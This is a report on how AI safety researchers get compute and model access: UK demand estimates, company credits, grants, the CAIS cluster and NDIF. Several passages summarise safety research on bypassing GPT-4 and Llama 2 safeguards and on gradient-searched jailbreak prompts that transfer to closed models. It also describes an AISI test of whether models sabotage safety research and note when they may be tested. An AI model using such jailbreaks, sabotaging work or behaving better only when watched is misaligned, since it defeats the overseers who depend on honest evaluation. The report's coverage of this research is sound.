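BIST also commissioned Technopolis, another consultancy, to study future demand. According to Salmon, Technopolis estimates that the UK currently needs 33 to 40 billion GPU hours a year, measured in H100s, and will need 1.1 trillion by 2031.

The current figure of 33 to 40 billion hours is hard to believe. An H100 provides at most 8,760 hours a year, so reaching that figure would take 3.8 to 4.6 million of them running all year. That is at least 17 times the number of GPUs in Colossus 1, the data centre that Anthropic leased in May. At $2.35 an hour, renting them would cost $78 billion to $94 billion a year. By comparison, the UK government plans to invest up to £2 billion in public compute until 2030, according to a minister's answer to the House of Lords published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

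Salmon also reports, from the same study, that national programmes meet about 15% of the UK's demand for advanced compute. On the Technopolis estimate, that 15% would be 5 to 6 billion GPU hours a year. Isambard-AI and Dawn together can provide at most 57 million, about 1% of that. Isambard-AI is the country's most powerful public machine, so other national computers can't supply the remaining 99%.

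The two figures may measure different things. The 15% could be a share of users or survey answers rather than hours, and the billions could include computing that people would like but don't have. The units or the scaling method could also be wrong. If 57 million hours were 15% of demand, total demand would be about 380 million hours, roughly a hundredth of the reported estimate. This gap is a good reason not to use the reported estimate for planning, although it doesn't establish the correct number.

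The study's survey may have introduced error. *UK High-Performance Computing for AI*, the questionnaire from Technopolis and London Economics, covered people's current use, expected growth and barriers to access. Technopolis acknowledges that the answers probably over-represent people who already use national facilities. If it applied their usage to a much larger population of researchers and companies, even a modest bias would add a large amount to the total.

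Almost half of the users surveyed ran their work on local or private clusters, and national facilities accounted for just under a third of academic use. The survey over-represents users of national facilities, so the true share may be lower. If so, most academic computing still depends on what each university can afford.

The forecast's growth rate may also be more reliable than its starting point, if the same error affects both ends. Demand would grow about 28 to 33 times by 2031, from 33 or 40 billion hours to 1.1 trillion. The government plans to expand AIRR twentyfold by 2030. If demand grows as fast as Technopolis expects, AIRR will meet a smaller share of it than it does now, even if every new machine arrives on time.

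## Company credits, donor grants and a nonprofit cluster

Researchers who can't get enough time on public machines can ask companies and donors. Companies mostly give credits. Most of their awards are small, and some of the donors make the models that the researchers study. Governments and philanthropies give grants, which can pay for computing as well as salaries. The Center for AI Safety runs a cluster of 256 GPUs for safety research.

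### Research credits from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Google gives credits for its cloud, where researchers can rent GPUs. Under Google's *Application guidelines*, faculty members and postdocs can get up to $5,000 once, and PhD students up to $1,000 a year. Google has also offered the larger award to researchers at nonprofit labs, which must aim to expand academic research and advance open scientific knowledge. A safety charity that publishes its work could probably qualify, but one that withholds some results might not.

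OpenAI and Anthropic give researchers credits for their APIs. OpenAI supports work on alignment, interpretability, robustness, misuse, fairness and the effects of AI on society. Anthropic limits its credits to safety and alignment topics it considers high priority.

| Scheme | Award | Who can apply | Time to a decision | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud research credits | Up to $5,000 once, or $1,000 a year for PhD students | Staff and PhD students at universities and nonprofit research institutions in listed countries | Six to eight weeks | 365 days after redemption |
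| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 | People affiliated with a research organisation, and research nonprofits | Reviews every three months | 12 months, with no extension |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | $1,000, or more in rare cases | Safety and alignment researchers in countries where Claude is available | Reviews every month | Not stated |

The OpenAI row combines its programme page with the eligibility rules in OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*.

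These awards buy little GPU time. At the median advertised H100 price of October 2026, $3.53 an hour, $1,000 would rent an eight-GPU server for 35 hours, though Google's own rates may differ. At the same price, $5,000 would buy about 1,400 GPU hours. That is enough for more than a hundred of the 12-hour training runs in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, but only 7% of the hours that Tice and colleagues needed to train one model from scratch.

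API credits also run out quickly in a large study. One sample application to NAIRR was for $16,000 to use an OpenAI model for a year. At that rate, $1,000 would last about three weeks. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) recommends that a research programme with many members apply once and share the credits, so a standard $1,000 award split between ten people comes to $100 each.

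Review dates also affect how soon researchers can get credits. OpenAI reviews applications in March, June, September and December and can take another four weeks to add the credits, so a team that just misses a round could wait four months. Anthropic decides on the first Monday of each month. It receives thousands of applications a month, can reject one for any reason, and doesn't reply to those it rejects.

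Anthropic's programme excludes fine-tuning and unreleased models. Researchers who need to repeat a test on a retired model can sometimes get access through a separate form, at the standard price.

OpenAI has a much larger programme for academics in general. In July 2026 it offered 100,000 of them free access to its most advanced models through 2027 for scientific and mathematical research, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). Each can invite four collaborators from the same institution. A ChatGPT account can help a safety researcher write code or check an argument, but testing a model on thousands of prompts normally requires an API.

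### Why a credit does not reserve a GPU

A cloud credit pays for a GPU only if the researcher can get one. Cloud companies limit how many GPUs each account can use, and new accounts often start with a limit of zero. The researcher has to request a higher limit, and the company can refuse. Even with a higher limit, the researcher may find no free machine of the right type. The credit can then pay for storage or ordinary processors, but not for work that needs a GPU.

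Under Google's *Terms of Service for Teaching, Learning, and Research credit programs*, researchers must activate an award within 60 days of the start date in their application, and then have 365 days to use it. Waiting for GPU quota uses up that time, so someone who waits two months after activating has ten months left. Researchers can't transfer the credit to a colleague or spend it with another cloud company that has GPUs free.

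Rising prices are a separate problem. Google asks applicants to estimate their costs with its pricing calculator, but prices can change before the work is done. If Google's prices had risen as fast as one-year H100 contracts did between October 2025 and March 2026, a postdoc who had planned to spend the full $5,000 could have finished only 72% of the work. To apply for a second award, the postdoc would have had to refer two other qualified applicants to the scheme.

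Google can issue its research credits in instalments, and it reserves the right to revoke awards and change the criteria at any time. The credits require a billing account, so a job that keeps running after they are used up could leave the team with a bill. Teams should therefore set a spending limit or watch their jobs closely.

API credits avoid some of these problems because the lab runs the GPUs. If token prices for the models in a study fell as much as Nvidia reported for May to November 2026, a credit awarded in May would have bought more than twice as many tokens by November. But the labs limit how fast each account can send requests, and a team can't hold an OpenAI credit for more than a year to wait for lower prices.

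### Did companies cut research credits in 2026?

The April 2026 reports about Microsoft concerned start-ups and ordinary cloud customers, and don't show that it cut any research scheme. Under the idle-server rule Longport described, a start-up could keep its free credits but lose the machine it was using them on. Academics with credits would face the same risk if Microsoft applied the rule to them.

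Sources conflict on whether OpenAI's Researcher Access route is still open. *OpenAI for Startups*, an entry on a personal website, states that OpenAI had stopped offering start-up credits by 14 September 2026 and that the Researcher Access route is no longer available either. But OpenAI was still inviting researchers to apply on its own page in August. The entry mentions researchers only in passing, so OpenAI's page is the better guide, although the company may have closed the scheme between the two dates.

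The clearest interruption in company support came before the shortage. By September 2025, NAIRR had stopped taking requests for the Nvidia, Amazon and Google clouds.

Companies can also cut back without announcing it. Google listed the same maximum awards of $5,000 and $1,000 in 2024. If it kept them through 2026, each award bought fewer GPU hours as rental prices rose. A company could also approve fewer applications. Anthropic says roughly how many applications it receives but not how many it accepts, so outsiders would struggle to notice a drop in approvals.

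### Grants that pay for compute

A research grant can be hundreds of times larger than a company credit. The Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research led by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), awarded grants of £50,000 to £1 million in 2025, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. The first round gave more than £27 million to over 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each.

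Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic support the project, along with public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia and several philanthropies. The project can add cloud computing and API credits to a grant. AISI's researchers can also help a team shape its experiments, which is useful to groups that lack experienced supervisors.

The fund grew well beyond its original plan. When Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, joined in July 2025, the coalition planned to spend up to $20 million (Schmidt Sciences, 2025), with grants of up to $1.3 million. At the same exchange rate, the first round came to about $35 million. The project is now closed to applications. AISI said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, but it expects to offer other academic grants.

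A team with a large grant could also rent a server on a one-year contract, which would fix the price and let the team keep the server while other customers competed for GPUs by the hour. At the March 2026 price, a year's rent for a server with eight H100s would take 13% of a $1.3 million grant.

A team that rents later bears the risk of a price increase itself. If it budgets $100,000 for H100s at the October 2025 contract price of $1.70 an hour, it can plan on about 58,800 hours. At the March 2026 price of $2.35, the same budget covers only about 42,600. Buying the missing hours would cost another $38,000, which has to come from salaries or a second request to the funder. The Alignment Project doesn't state publicly whether it would cover such an increase.

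| Support | What the donor fixes | Who pays if GPU rents rise |
|---|---|---|
| Cash grant | A sum of money | The research team, unless it already has a fixed-price contract |
| Cloud credit | A sum of money with one company | The research team, which gets fewer hours |
| Award of GPU hours | A number of hours | The supplier or funder, for as long as it honours the award |
| Place on a donor's rented cluster | A period of access | The donor, when it renews its contract |

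Applicants can reduce the risk from rising GPU prices by asking for GPU hours instead of money, or by including a reserve in the budget. The reserve has to be large, because it must cover higher prices as well as the usual failed runs.

Schmidt Sciences has also helped some of its grantees get compute. By September 2025, new outside applicants could use the Center for AI Safety's cluster only if they had a Schmidt Sciences grant for AI safety research. The cluster is free for researchers, so higher GPU rents don't reduce what their grants can buy.

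### The Center for AI Safety's cluster

The cluster has 32 servers, each with eight 80 GB A100s. One server has enough memory for a 70-billion-parameter model at 16-bit precision, and two could hold the 405-billion-parameter Llama model.

The center almost certainly rents these machines. Its documentation describes the cluster as hosted in Oracle's cloud and lists the servers by Oracle's catalogue name. *Center for AI Safety*, a case study by WEKA, which sold the center storage software, also describes machines in Oracle's cloud and savings on cloud storage bills. Neither source gives the contract's length or price.

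The programme cost $2.8 million in 2023, according to Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, which summarises the center's tax return. If all 256 GPUs had run all year, they would have supplied 2.24 million GPU hours at $1.25 each. The hourly cost is a rough estimate because the cluster opened in February and the $2.8 million may include staff costs.

Buying the GPUs might have been cheaper than renting in the long run. Khandelwal and colleagues found in 2024 that a machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000, so 32 of these machines would have cost less than $6.4 million. At its 2023 rate, the center would have spent that much on the programme in about two years and three months. But a buyer also has to pay for a building, electricity, a fast network and repairs. Steven Basart, who led research and development at the center, told WEKA that few researchers can build their own cluster,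 and that pooling resources spreads the cost. Renting let a small nonprofit start quickly, but the nonprofit will have no GPUs to keep when the contract ends.

### What the cluster has produced

By November 2023, about 200 people were using the cluster for 63 projects, and it had supported 32 papers (Center for AI Safety, 2023). By the end of 2024, it had supported around 350 researchers and 109 papers, 77 of them that year, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024). Those papers had more than 4,000 citations.

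As part of this work, one team found an automatic way to bypass the safety guardrails of GPT-4 and other systems. Another spent a few hundred dollars removing the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2, which then refused fewer than 1% of harmful requests. A third built a lie detector based on a model's answers to unrelated follow-up questions after a suspected lie. The center's list also includes papers on Android malware and software vulnerabilities, so the center has interpreted AI safety broadly.

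In the center's user survey, 70% of the labs that responded said their project would have been impossible at its current scope without the cluster. The other 30% said the cluster significantly sped up their work. These answers are encouraging but weak evidence, because the center surveyed people who depended on it for free computing. The center also didn't report how many labs responded.

The average share per user is a better sign of the cluster's value. Split evenly among 200 users, 256 GPUs could have provided each person with about 11,200 GPU hours a year. That is slightly more than the largest Gateway award on the UK's public machines and about eight times what $5,000 buys at the October 2026 advertised price, although on slower chips.

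### How users share the machine

Center for AI Safety staff approve each project, and the project's leader can initially add up to four collaborators. Users then compete for time in a queue rather than receiving a ration of GPU hours. The scheduling software ranks jobs by size, waiting time and how much computing the group has already used. Groups that ask for more GPUs than they need therefore wait longer for later jobs.

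This system suits many short experiments better than a few large ones. The software gives lower priority to jobs that need many GPUs, and no job can run longer than 48 hours without special approval. Training one of Tice and colleagues' models takes 104 days on eight H100s, and would take longer on A100s. Under the 48-hour limit, the team would have to save its progress and restart the job more than 50 times. Reserving GPUs in advance may be impossible before conference deadlines.

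The center reviews projects in February, June and October, after the main deadlines. Project leaders must report on their research to keep their access. Staff consider the new proposal and the team's earlier output when deciding on an extension, which favors productive groups over teams whose experiments failed.

Work that improves an AI system's general capabilities is not eligible, even if it also makes the system safer. The center wants to avoid supporting research that speeds up AI development. Staff have to judge whether each project qualifies. For example, a better method for training a model to follow instructions might make the model both safer and more useful.

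Sharing a cluster also requires managing storage. Basart told WEKA that one user unexpectedly generated 50 terabytes of data, and that researchers kept separate copies of the same datasets. Each user now gets 500 gigabytes by default, enough for three copies of a 70-billion-parameter model. The Center for AI Safety keeps popular models in a shared folder so users don't have to store their own copies.

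### Who can still join

The cluster was once open to a wider group, but admission had narrowed by 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster* stated that the center was not accepting applications and that limited capacity made the cluster primarily a resource for professors. By September 2025, the center was accepting new outside applications only from Schmidt Sciences grantees, who had to request access by email.

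The cluster is therefore a poor fallback for most groups that the public schemes turn down. A nonprofit without a Schmidt Sciences grant would first have to win one, and an independent researcher would probably need to join an approved project as a collaborator. Participants in training programmes and other early-career researchers have been able to get limited access to some of the servers, but the September 2025 restriction included no exception for them.

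The center closed general admission before GPU rents surged in 2026, so the shortage didn't cause the restriction, but it could make expansion harder. Even A100s cost more to rent by October 2026 than in January, so the center may have to pay more when its contract with Oracle comes up for renewal.

### Can researchers criticise the companies that support them?

A researcher who depends on a lab's credits has a reason to avoid angering the lab, and might tone down a finding or choose a less sensitive topic. Direct evidence that API credits have had either effect is lacking and would be hard to collect, because a dropped project leaves no paper to examine.

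The published terms show how companies can influence which questions researchers study. Anthropic supports the topics it considers important and doesn't explain its rejections. Its usage policy still applies to researchers who try to make Claude produce forbidden answers, and the company can act against their accounts if too many prompts break the rules. Researchers can get an exemption by asking an Anthropic employee they already work closely with to start an internal approval process. Researchers with the closest ties to the company may therefore have the most freedom to attack the model.

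Anthropic has this rule because it receives thousands of applications, and a general exemption could protect people who want to misuse the model. It directs researchers who study jailbreaking to a separate programme that rewards them for finding weaknesses. OpenAI also applies its usage policies to researchers, but anyone who believes it suspended them by mistake can appeal.

Paying for the API doesn't solve this problem, because the usage policies apply to paying customers too. Many groups could replace a $1,000 credit with their own money, so a lab has more influence through its control of the account than through the credit. Researchers who study open-weight models on a university or nonprofit machine avoid that control, although their results may not apply to the lab's own models.

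Lab-funded research can still be public. The Anthropic Fellows Program pays people to do four months of safety research aimed at producing public work. According to Anthropic, more than 80% of fellows in earlier cohorts produced papers. This is good evidence that the company lets fellows publish, but not that they can freely criticise it. Fellows work on Anthropic's research priorities and have mentors from its staff.

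An intermediary can put some distance between a company and the researchers it funds. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI helped set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023, with more than $10 million from the companies and several philanthropies. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, managed the fund at first. In June 2025, the institute announced that it was winding down, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The forum, which the same four companies founded, announced the new grantees itself.

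The Alignment Project has a wider mix of supporters, so a researcher who upsets one company doesn't necessarily lose the grant. But AISI tests the models of some of the companies that support its fund. Public money and an expert advisory board reduce these companies' influence over individual awards, but the project would still be smaller without the companies' support.

Researchers can also check what conditions a credit programme places on publishing. Google's research credit terms don't require researchers to show the company their results before publication, but Google asks them to acknowledge the award. A separate Google programme from 2024 offered extra credits to researchers who signed a non-disclosure agreement and a marketing release (Google). The agreement may have covered only unreleased products, since participants could influence how those were developed, but a safety researcher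 would need to know that before signing. OpenAI asks applicants to read its sharing and publication policy.

Freedom to publish means less if the donor can withdraw support afterwards, and Google can revoke its credits at any time. A stronger agreement would guarantee the award for its full term regardless of the findings and bar the donor from delaying or blocking a paper.

The Center for AI Safety asks users to state in their papers that the opinions are their own and not necessarily the sponsors'. It also says on its website that it supported the research but isn't responsible for it. These disclaimers protect both sides, but the center still decides which projects to renew.

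The center has its own donors and political aims. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc* lists $13 million in grants to the center in 2023 and 2024, including $9.2 million from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. OpenAI's foundation gave $333,333, or less than 3%. Grantable dates that grant to 2024, after the 2023 paper on bypassing GPT-4's guardrails, so the paper can't show whether the money affected later research.

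The center's advocacy arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and the center said in 2023 that it was advising Elon Musk's company xAI. A researcher who used the center's cluster and opposed the bill or wanted to criticise xAI could therefore have felt the same pressure as someone who relied on a lab's credits.

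## Shared access to the internals of large models

API credits from labs mostly give researchers access to a model's text output, which isn't enough to study how the model produces it. Researchers can look inside an open-weight model, but the largest ones need more GPUs than most academics have. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a public service run by Northeastern University in Boston, hosts large open-weight models on a shared machine and lets researchers experiment on their internals from a laptop. To look inside a closed model, researchers also need the company's permission.

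### What a model's text leaves out

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors who see only a model's replies can show that a fault exists but not that it is absent, because they can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. A company that knows the test prompts can also train its model to pass them without fixing the fault.

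Their main example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model changes its answers to suit a user's politics. With text alone, the auditor can compare replies to conservative and liberal users, find no difference in a thousand pairs, and still miss the one topic where the model panders. With activations, the auditor can train a small classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's internal state. If the classifier fails, the model is much less likely to be using that information.

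The classifier could also fail because it is too simple to find the pattern. If it succeeds, the auditor learns that the model contains the information but not whether the model uses it. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

Researchers looking for jailbreaks can use gradients to find which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a harmful reply. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish that no human tester would think of typing. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running this search on an open model and then trying the resulting prompts on the closed one. Work on open models can reveal weaknesses in closed ones, though not reliably.

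*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for text-only audits, which show how a system behaves in practice and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. The paper treats text-only access as the minimum for an audit and leaves open when auditors need more. This is compatible with the view of Casper and colleagues, who want auditors to have access to internals as well as text.

How much access a study needs depends on its subject. Bucknall and Trager reviewed published papers and interviewed AI researchers for *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023). Most evaluations at the time only required sending prompts to a model, preferably after some fine-tuning. Interpretability research often required reading and changing the model's internals. Some researchers had dropped projects because they couldn't get suitable access to the most capable models.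 The interviewees agreed that mature interpretability methods would be valuable for safety testing, but disagreed about whether the field could develop them.

### Levels of access

| Level | What the researcher gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The model's replies | Tests of behaviour and hand-written jailbreaks |
| Token probabilities | How likely the model was to pick each next token | Estimates of how likely a given reply is, and better-guided attacks |
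| Fine-tuning | A retrained version, usually on the host's servers | A search for abilities that safety training has hidden |
| Activations and gradients | The model's intermediate numbers, and how changes would affect the result | Interpretability and stronger attacks |
| Full weights | A copy of the model | All of these, on the researcher's own hardware |

Token probabilities can save a lot of sampling. If a model gives a particular reply once in 10,000 attempts, a researcher who sees only text may need thousands of attempts to find it. With access to token probabilities, the researcher can run that reply through the model once and multiply the probabilities of its tokens to calculate how likely it is.

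A company doesn't have to offer the levels in this order, and could sell fine-tuning while hiding token probabilities, for example. Bucknall and Trager also distinguish between reading a model's internals and changing them. The difference matters because a pattern in the activations may accompany a behaviour without causing it, and researchers can test for causation by altering the pattern. Bucknall and Trager count information about the model, including its training data and earlier versions, as a form of access too.

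Structured access covers arrangements between text-only access and full access to the weights. The host lets outsiders use a model under controls meant to prevent misuse and copying. Bucknall and Trager want each researcher to get the least access that the study requires. They recommend that companies build "research APIs" that offer token probabilities, fine-tuning, more information about each model, families of related models, and continued access to old versions. These core features don't include activations or gradients, so a company could follow the recommendations in full and still exclude most interpretability work.

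Casper and colleagues propose broader access, in which researchers can run any procedure on a model's internals but can't copy the weights. NDIF comes close to this for open-weight models.

### One experiment, step by step

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the service with an experiment on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The researcher gives the model the prompt "The truth is the" and makes three of its neurons (individual units in the network) far more active than usual to see how this affects the next word.

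1. The researcher writes a few lines of Python with nnsight, NDIF's free software library. The code names the model, the prompt, a layer about halfway through the network and the three neurons. It sets the neurons to a value of 10 and marks the results that the researcher wants back.
2. Instead of running the experiment, nnsight records it as an "intervention graph", which lists the operations and the points where they connect to the model's own computation. It sends this to NDIF as a text file.
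3. NDIF passes the file to the GPUs that already hold the model. If the model is spread over several GPUs, each one receives the whole graph and applies it to its own part.
4. The model processes the prompt. When it reaches the chosen layer, the server overwrites the three values, and the model continues from the altered numbers.
5. The server returns the marked results, and the researcher's program carries on as if the model had run on the laptop.

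The altered model produces "lie" instead of "truth". The researcher in this example requests only the output, but could request the activations of any layer in the same way.

Researchers using a remote model can save time by downloading only the activations they need. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 126 layers, and each outputs 16,384 values per token. For a text of 1,000 tokens at 16-bit precision, one layer's activations take up about 33 MB and all the layers' take up 4.1 GB. At 60 MB a second, the network speed in one of Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' tests, the single layer arrives in about half a second and the full set in over a minute. Researchers can avoid most of this traffic by running the analysis on the server and downloading only the final figures.

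NDIF also saves the time it takes to load a model. When Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran models on an ordinary research server, the loading time grew almost in proportion to the model's size. With NDIF it was negligible because the models were already in memory. Sending the experiment over the network added a roughly constant delay, so NDIF was faster for models from 3 billion parameters up to 66 billion, the largest in the comparison.

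Several researchers can safely share one copy of a model because each intervention affects only the request that contains it. Anthropic's internal tool for similar work, Garçon, lets researchers run arbitrary code inside a model. That makes sharing unsafe, so each user needs a separate copy.

### What twenty groups save by sharing

Suppose that twenty groups want to study the 405-billion-parameter Llama model. They could each load a copy or share one.

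| | Twenty separate copies | One shared copy |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for weights | 16,200 GB | 810 GB |
| H100s | 320 | 16 |
| Or H200s | 160 | 8 |
| Rent for the H100s for 30 days at $2.35 an hour | $541,000 | $27,000 |

If twenty research groups share one copy of a large model, they need 95% fewer GPUs than if each group ran its own. Running twenty separate copies would take more GPUs than the Center for AI Safety has in its cluster.

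The saving depends on how much each group uses the model. If each of the twenty groups would use its own copy 5% of the time, or 36 hours a month, one shared copy can handle all their work. If each would use its own copy 20% of the time, they need four shared copies, and the saving falls to 80%. Groups that would keep their own copies busy around the clock save almost nothing by sharing, unless the server is more efficient when it processes several requests together.

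Interpretability suits sharing because researchers use GPUs in short bursts. Long training runs don't, although NDIF users can write small training loops.

### Who pays for NDIF and what it runs on

NSF announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern for NDIF. The award runs for four years from May 2024, and NSF had committed $6.2 million of it by October 2025, according to HigherGov, a website that tracks government awards.

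NDIF runs on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois that NSF also funds. Earlier descriptions, including one that NSF published in 2026, name a sister machine, DeltaAI, so the service has probably moved or used both. ACCESS's *CiDeR Resource Detail* lists Delta's GPUs as in production until 31 August 2027, about eight months before the NDIF grant ends. NSF may extend Delta's life or move the service to another machine, but researchers can't yet plan on either.

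The service is small. NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box*, in a copy from June 2026, lists one server with eight H200s and six servers with four A40s each, for a total of 32 GPUs. It offers four language models:

| Model | Parameters | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | Hot |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | Hot |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | Warm |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | Warm |

"Hot" probably means that the model is always in memory, and "warm" that NDIF loads it on request. The hardware is consistent with this, since the H200 server's 1,128 GB of GPU memory can hold either the largest Llama model or DeepSeek R1 but not both. R1 needs about 671 GB even at 8-bit precision. If this reading is right, the first group to use one of these models has to wait for it to load, and two groups that want different ones may have to take turns. The 70-billion-parameter model fits on a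 single A40 server.

Researchers can also request other models, including versions saved partway through training. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* shows an image generator and gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

NDIF is free to use. NDIF's *The Fabric* limits the NSF-funded machines to educational and research users with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. A British researcher could therefore use them through a US collaborator, which NAIRR doesn't allow. People who don't write code can run experiments from a browser. Anyone in the world can use nnsight on their own hardware, and the NDIF server software is also free, so a university with enough GPUs could run its own server.

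NDIF doesn't appear to publish a count of its users. It reports more than 1,200 members in its online chat group, more than 110 published papers and more than 100 universities and labs. None of these numbers measures how many people run experiments on the service in a given month. The papers include work with nnsight, which some researchers may have run only on their own GPUs.

Some evidence suggests that researchers need such a service. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and recorded the largest open-weight model in each. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets 25%. Much stronger open models were available by then. Hardware and engineering problems probably explain part of the gap, but some researchers choose small models because they are easier to understand.

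A researcher with an ACCESS allocation could also run the largest Llama model on Delta directly. ACCESS's *Delta GPU* reports that standard jobs on the H200 servers waited an average of 4.8 hours in the 30 days to 26 October 2026, with a longest wait of 74.3 hours. Jobs can run for at most 48 hours, and each new job has to load the model again. Delta deducts three times as much from an allocation for an H200 hour as for an A100 hour. A 48-hour job on a full server therefore uses the equivalent of 1,152 A100 hours, which is hard to justify for an experiment that needs two minutes of computing.

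### Closed models and the limits of permission

NDIF can't give researchers access to models such as Claude or GPT-5, because it doesn't have their weights. The companies that have the weights may give even a government evaluator only part of what it wants.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research. The AISI researchers placed each model in a simulated AI company, gave it a research task and looked for signs that it did the work badly on purpose. They tested GPT-5 and three Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. They could read the full chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works towards an answer, for the Anthropic models but not for GPT-5.

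The evaluators found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. Because a model may behave better than usual when it suspects a test, they also counted how often the models mentioned that they might be being tested. With reasoning turned on, Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3% of cases and the early Opus 4.5 in 17.1%. GPT-5 could have raised the same possibility in reasoning that the evaluators couldn't see, so the lack of confirmed sabotage is weaker evidence for GPT-5 than for the Anthropic models.

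A chain of thought isn't a complete record of a model's internals, and it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. But sharing it takes a company almost no compute, because the model has already generated it. A shortage of GPUs therefore can't explain AISI's gap in access to GPT-5.

The researchers also wanted their tests to resemble real use of Claude Code, so they worked out how its tools operated by intercepting the requests it sent to Anthropic's servers. Casper and colleagues argue that companies should give auditors code and documentation partly to spare them this kind of work.

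Most academics and nonprofits get less than AISI did.

| Arrangement | Who gets it | What they can study |
|---|---|---|
| API, with or without credits | Most researchers who apply or pay | Text, and sometimes token probabilities or fine-tuning |
| Pre-release testing | AISI and other evaluators that a company selects | Depends on the company |
| Visits to a company | METR and Redwood Research staff at OpenAI in 2026 | The behaviour of OpenAI's agents in one incident |
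| Embedded evaluators | Third parties, under pledges from Anthropic and OpenAI | Depends on how the companies carry out the pledges |
| Open-weight release | Anyone with enough hardware, or an NDIF account | All the internals, but of a different model from the company's best |

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedded third-party evaluators in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. That month, Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators who work inside a company could see far more than an API shows. But there will probably be few places, and they are more likely to go to experienced evaluation groups than to PhD students studying activations.

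Casper and colleagues also suggest hosting auditors on site, and point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries who visit nuclear facilities. These inspectors work under agreements between governments and the agency, while an AI company that made a voluntary pledge can choose its own evaluators and change the terms. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't specify what counts as appropriate.

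Companies could also offer remote access to their models' internals. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think a system like theirs could work for closed models without releasing the weights. One obstacle is that nnsight users download an outline of the model before they write an experiment, and a company may consider even the outline secret. The returned values could also expose the model's parameters. Casper and colleagues warn that some combinations of weights and activations may allow someone to reconstruct them.

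In one possible compromise, researchers would develop an experiment on a mock model and the company would then run it on the real one. The company would still have to check what it sends back, and someone would have to settle disputes over requests it refuses.

*Model access for third-parties*, a forum post, warns that the gap between what lab employees and outside safety researchers can use may widen. The author wants outside groups to make equal access a top priority for the next 6 to 12 months.

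### Sharing when GPUs are scarce

NDIF uses scarce GPUs efficiently and stays free for researchers when rental prices rise. It is most valuable to groups whose own GPUs can't hold a 70-billion-parameter model.

But every user depends on the same host. If the H200 server fails, NDIF may have nowhere else to run its largest models at a useful speed. If NSF or the University of Illinois decided to use Delta's GPUs for something else, all the users would be affected at once. Separate clusters for twenty groups would be wasteful, but the groups wouldn't all lose access on the same day. Another university could run the free server software, but it would have to find eight H200s to take over the largest models.

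Waits for a shared model also rise sharply as it gets busier. In a simple queue model where requests arrive at random and vary in length, the average wait equals the average request length multiplied by *u*/(1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of time that the server is busy. If requests take one minute on average, the average wait is 49 seconds at 45% use. If demand doubles and use reaches 90%, the wait is nine minutes, or 11 times as long. NDIF can run some requests side by side, so its real waits will differ, but waits on any shared server rise steeply as it nears capacity.

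A GPU shortage could increase demand for NDIF, which would then need rules about who goes first. It would also have to choose which large models to keep in memory, and groups that study unpopular models would wait longest.

Outside researchers who study closed models compete with the company's paying customers for GPUs, and Anthropic was already limiting its customers' use of Claude in the spring of 2026. Access to internals may also cost a company more than ordinary API access. If its tools resemble Garçon, each outside researcher needs a separate copy of the model, while thousands of customers can share one.

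Bucknall and Trager recommend keeping old models running. Researchers need these models to repeat earlier experiments, but GPU shortages also make this harder, because an old model with few users occupies GPUs that could run a newer one.

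## Would these arrangements hold up in a supply shock?

If a war, an earthquake or an export ban cut chip deliveries tomorrow, outside researchers would keep their computing time at first, because the machines they use are already running. They could lose it later if rental prices rose sharply, chips wore out and couldn't be replaced, a government reassigned public machines to other work, or companies stopped donating.

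The table treats each event separately, although a real supply shock could bring several at once. Entries in italics are inferences, and those in plain type follow from a scheme's published terms or the unit in which it makes awards.

| Arrangement | Sharp price rise | A year with few new chips | Order redirecting public machines | Companies withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University's own cluster | No change | *Slow loss as chips fail* | *No effect unless the university offers its machine* | No effect |
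| NAIRR, public machines | No change during an award | *Slow loss, worst on the oldest machines* | *Longer queues, as in 2020* | No effect |
| NAIRR, company contributions | *Companies may give less* | *Companies may give less* | *No direct effect* | Access ends |
| AIRR | No change during an award | *Slow loss, and late expansion* | UKRI can pause projects | *Little effect* |
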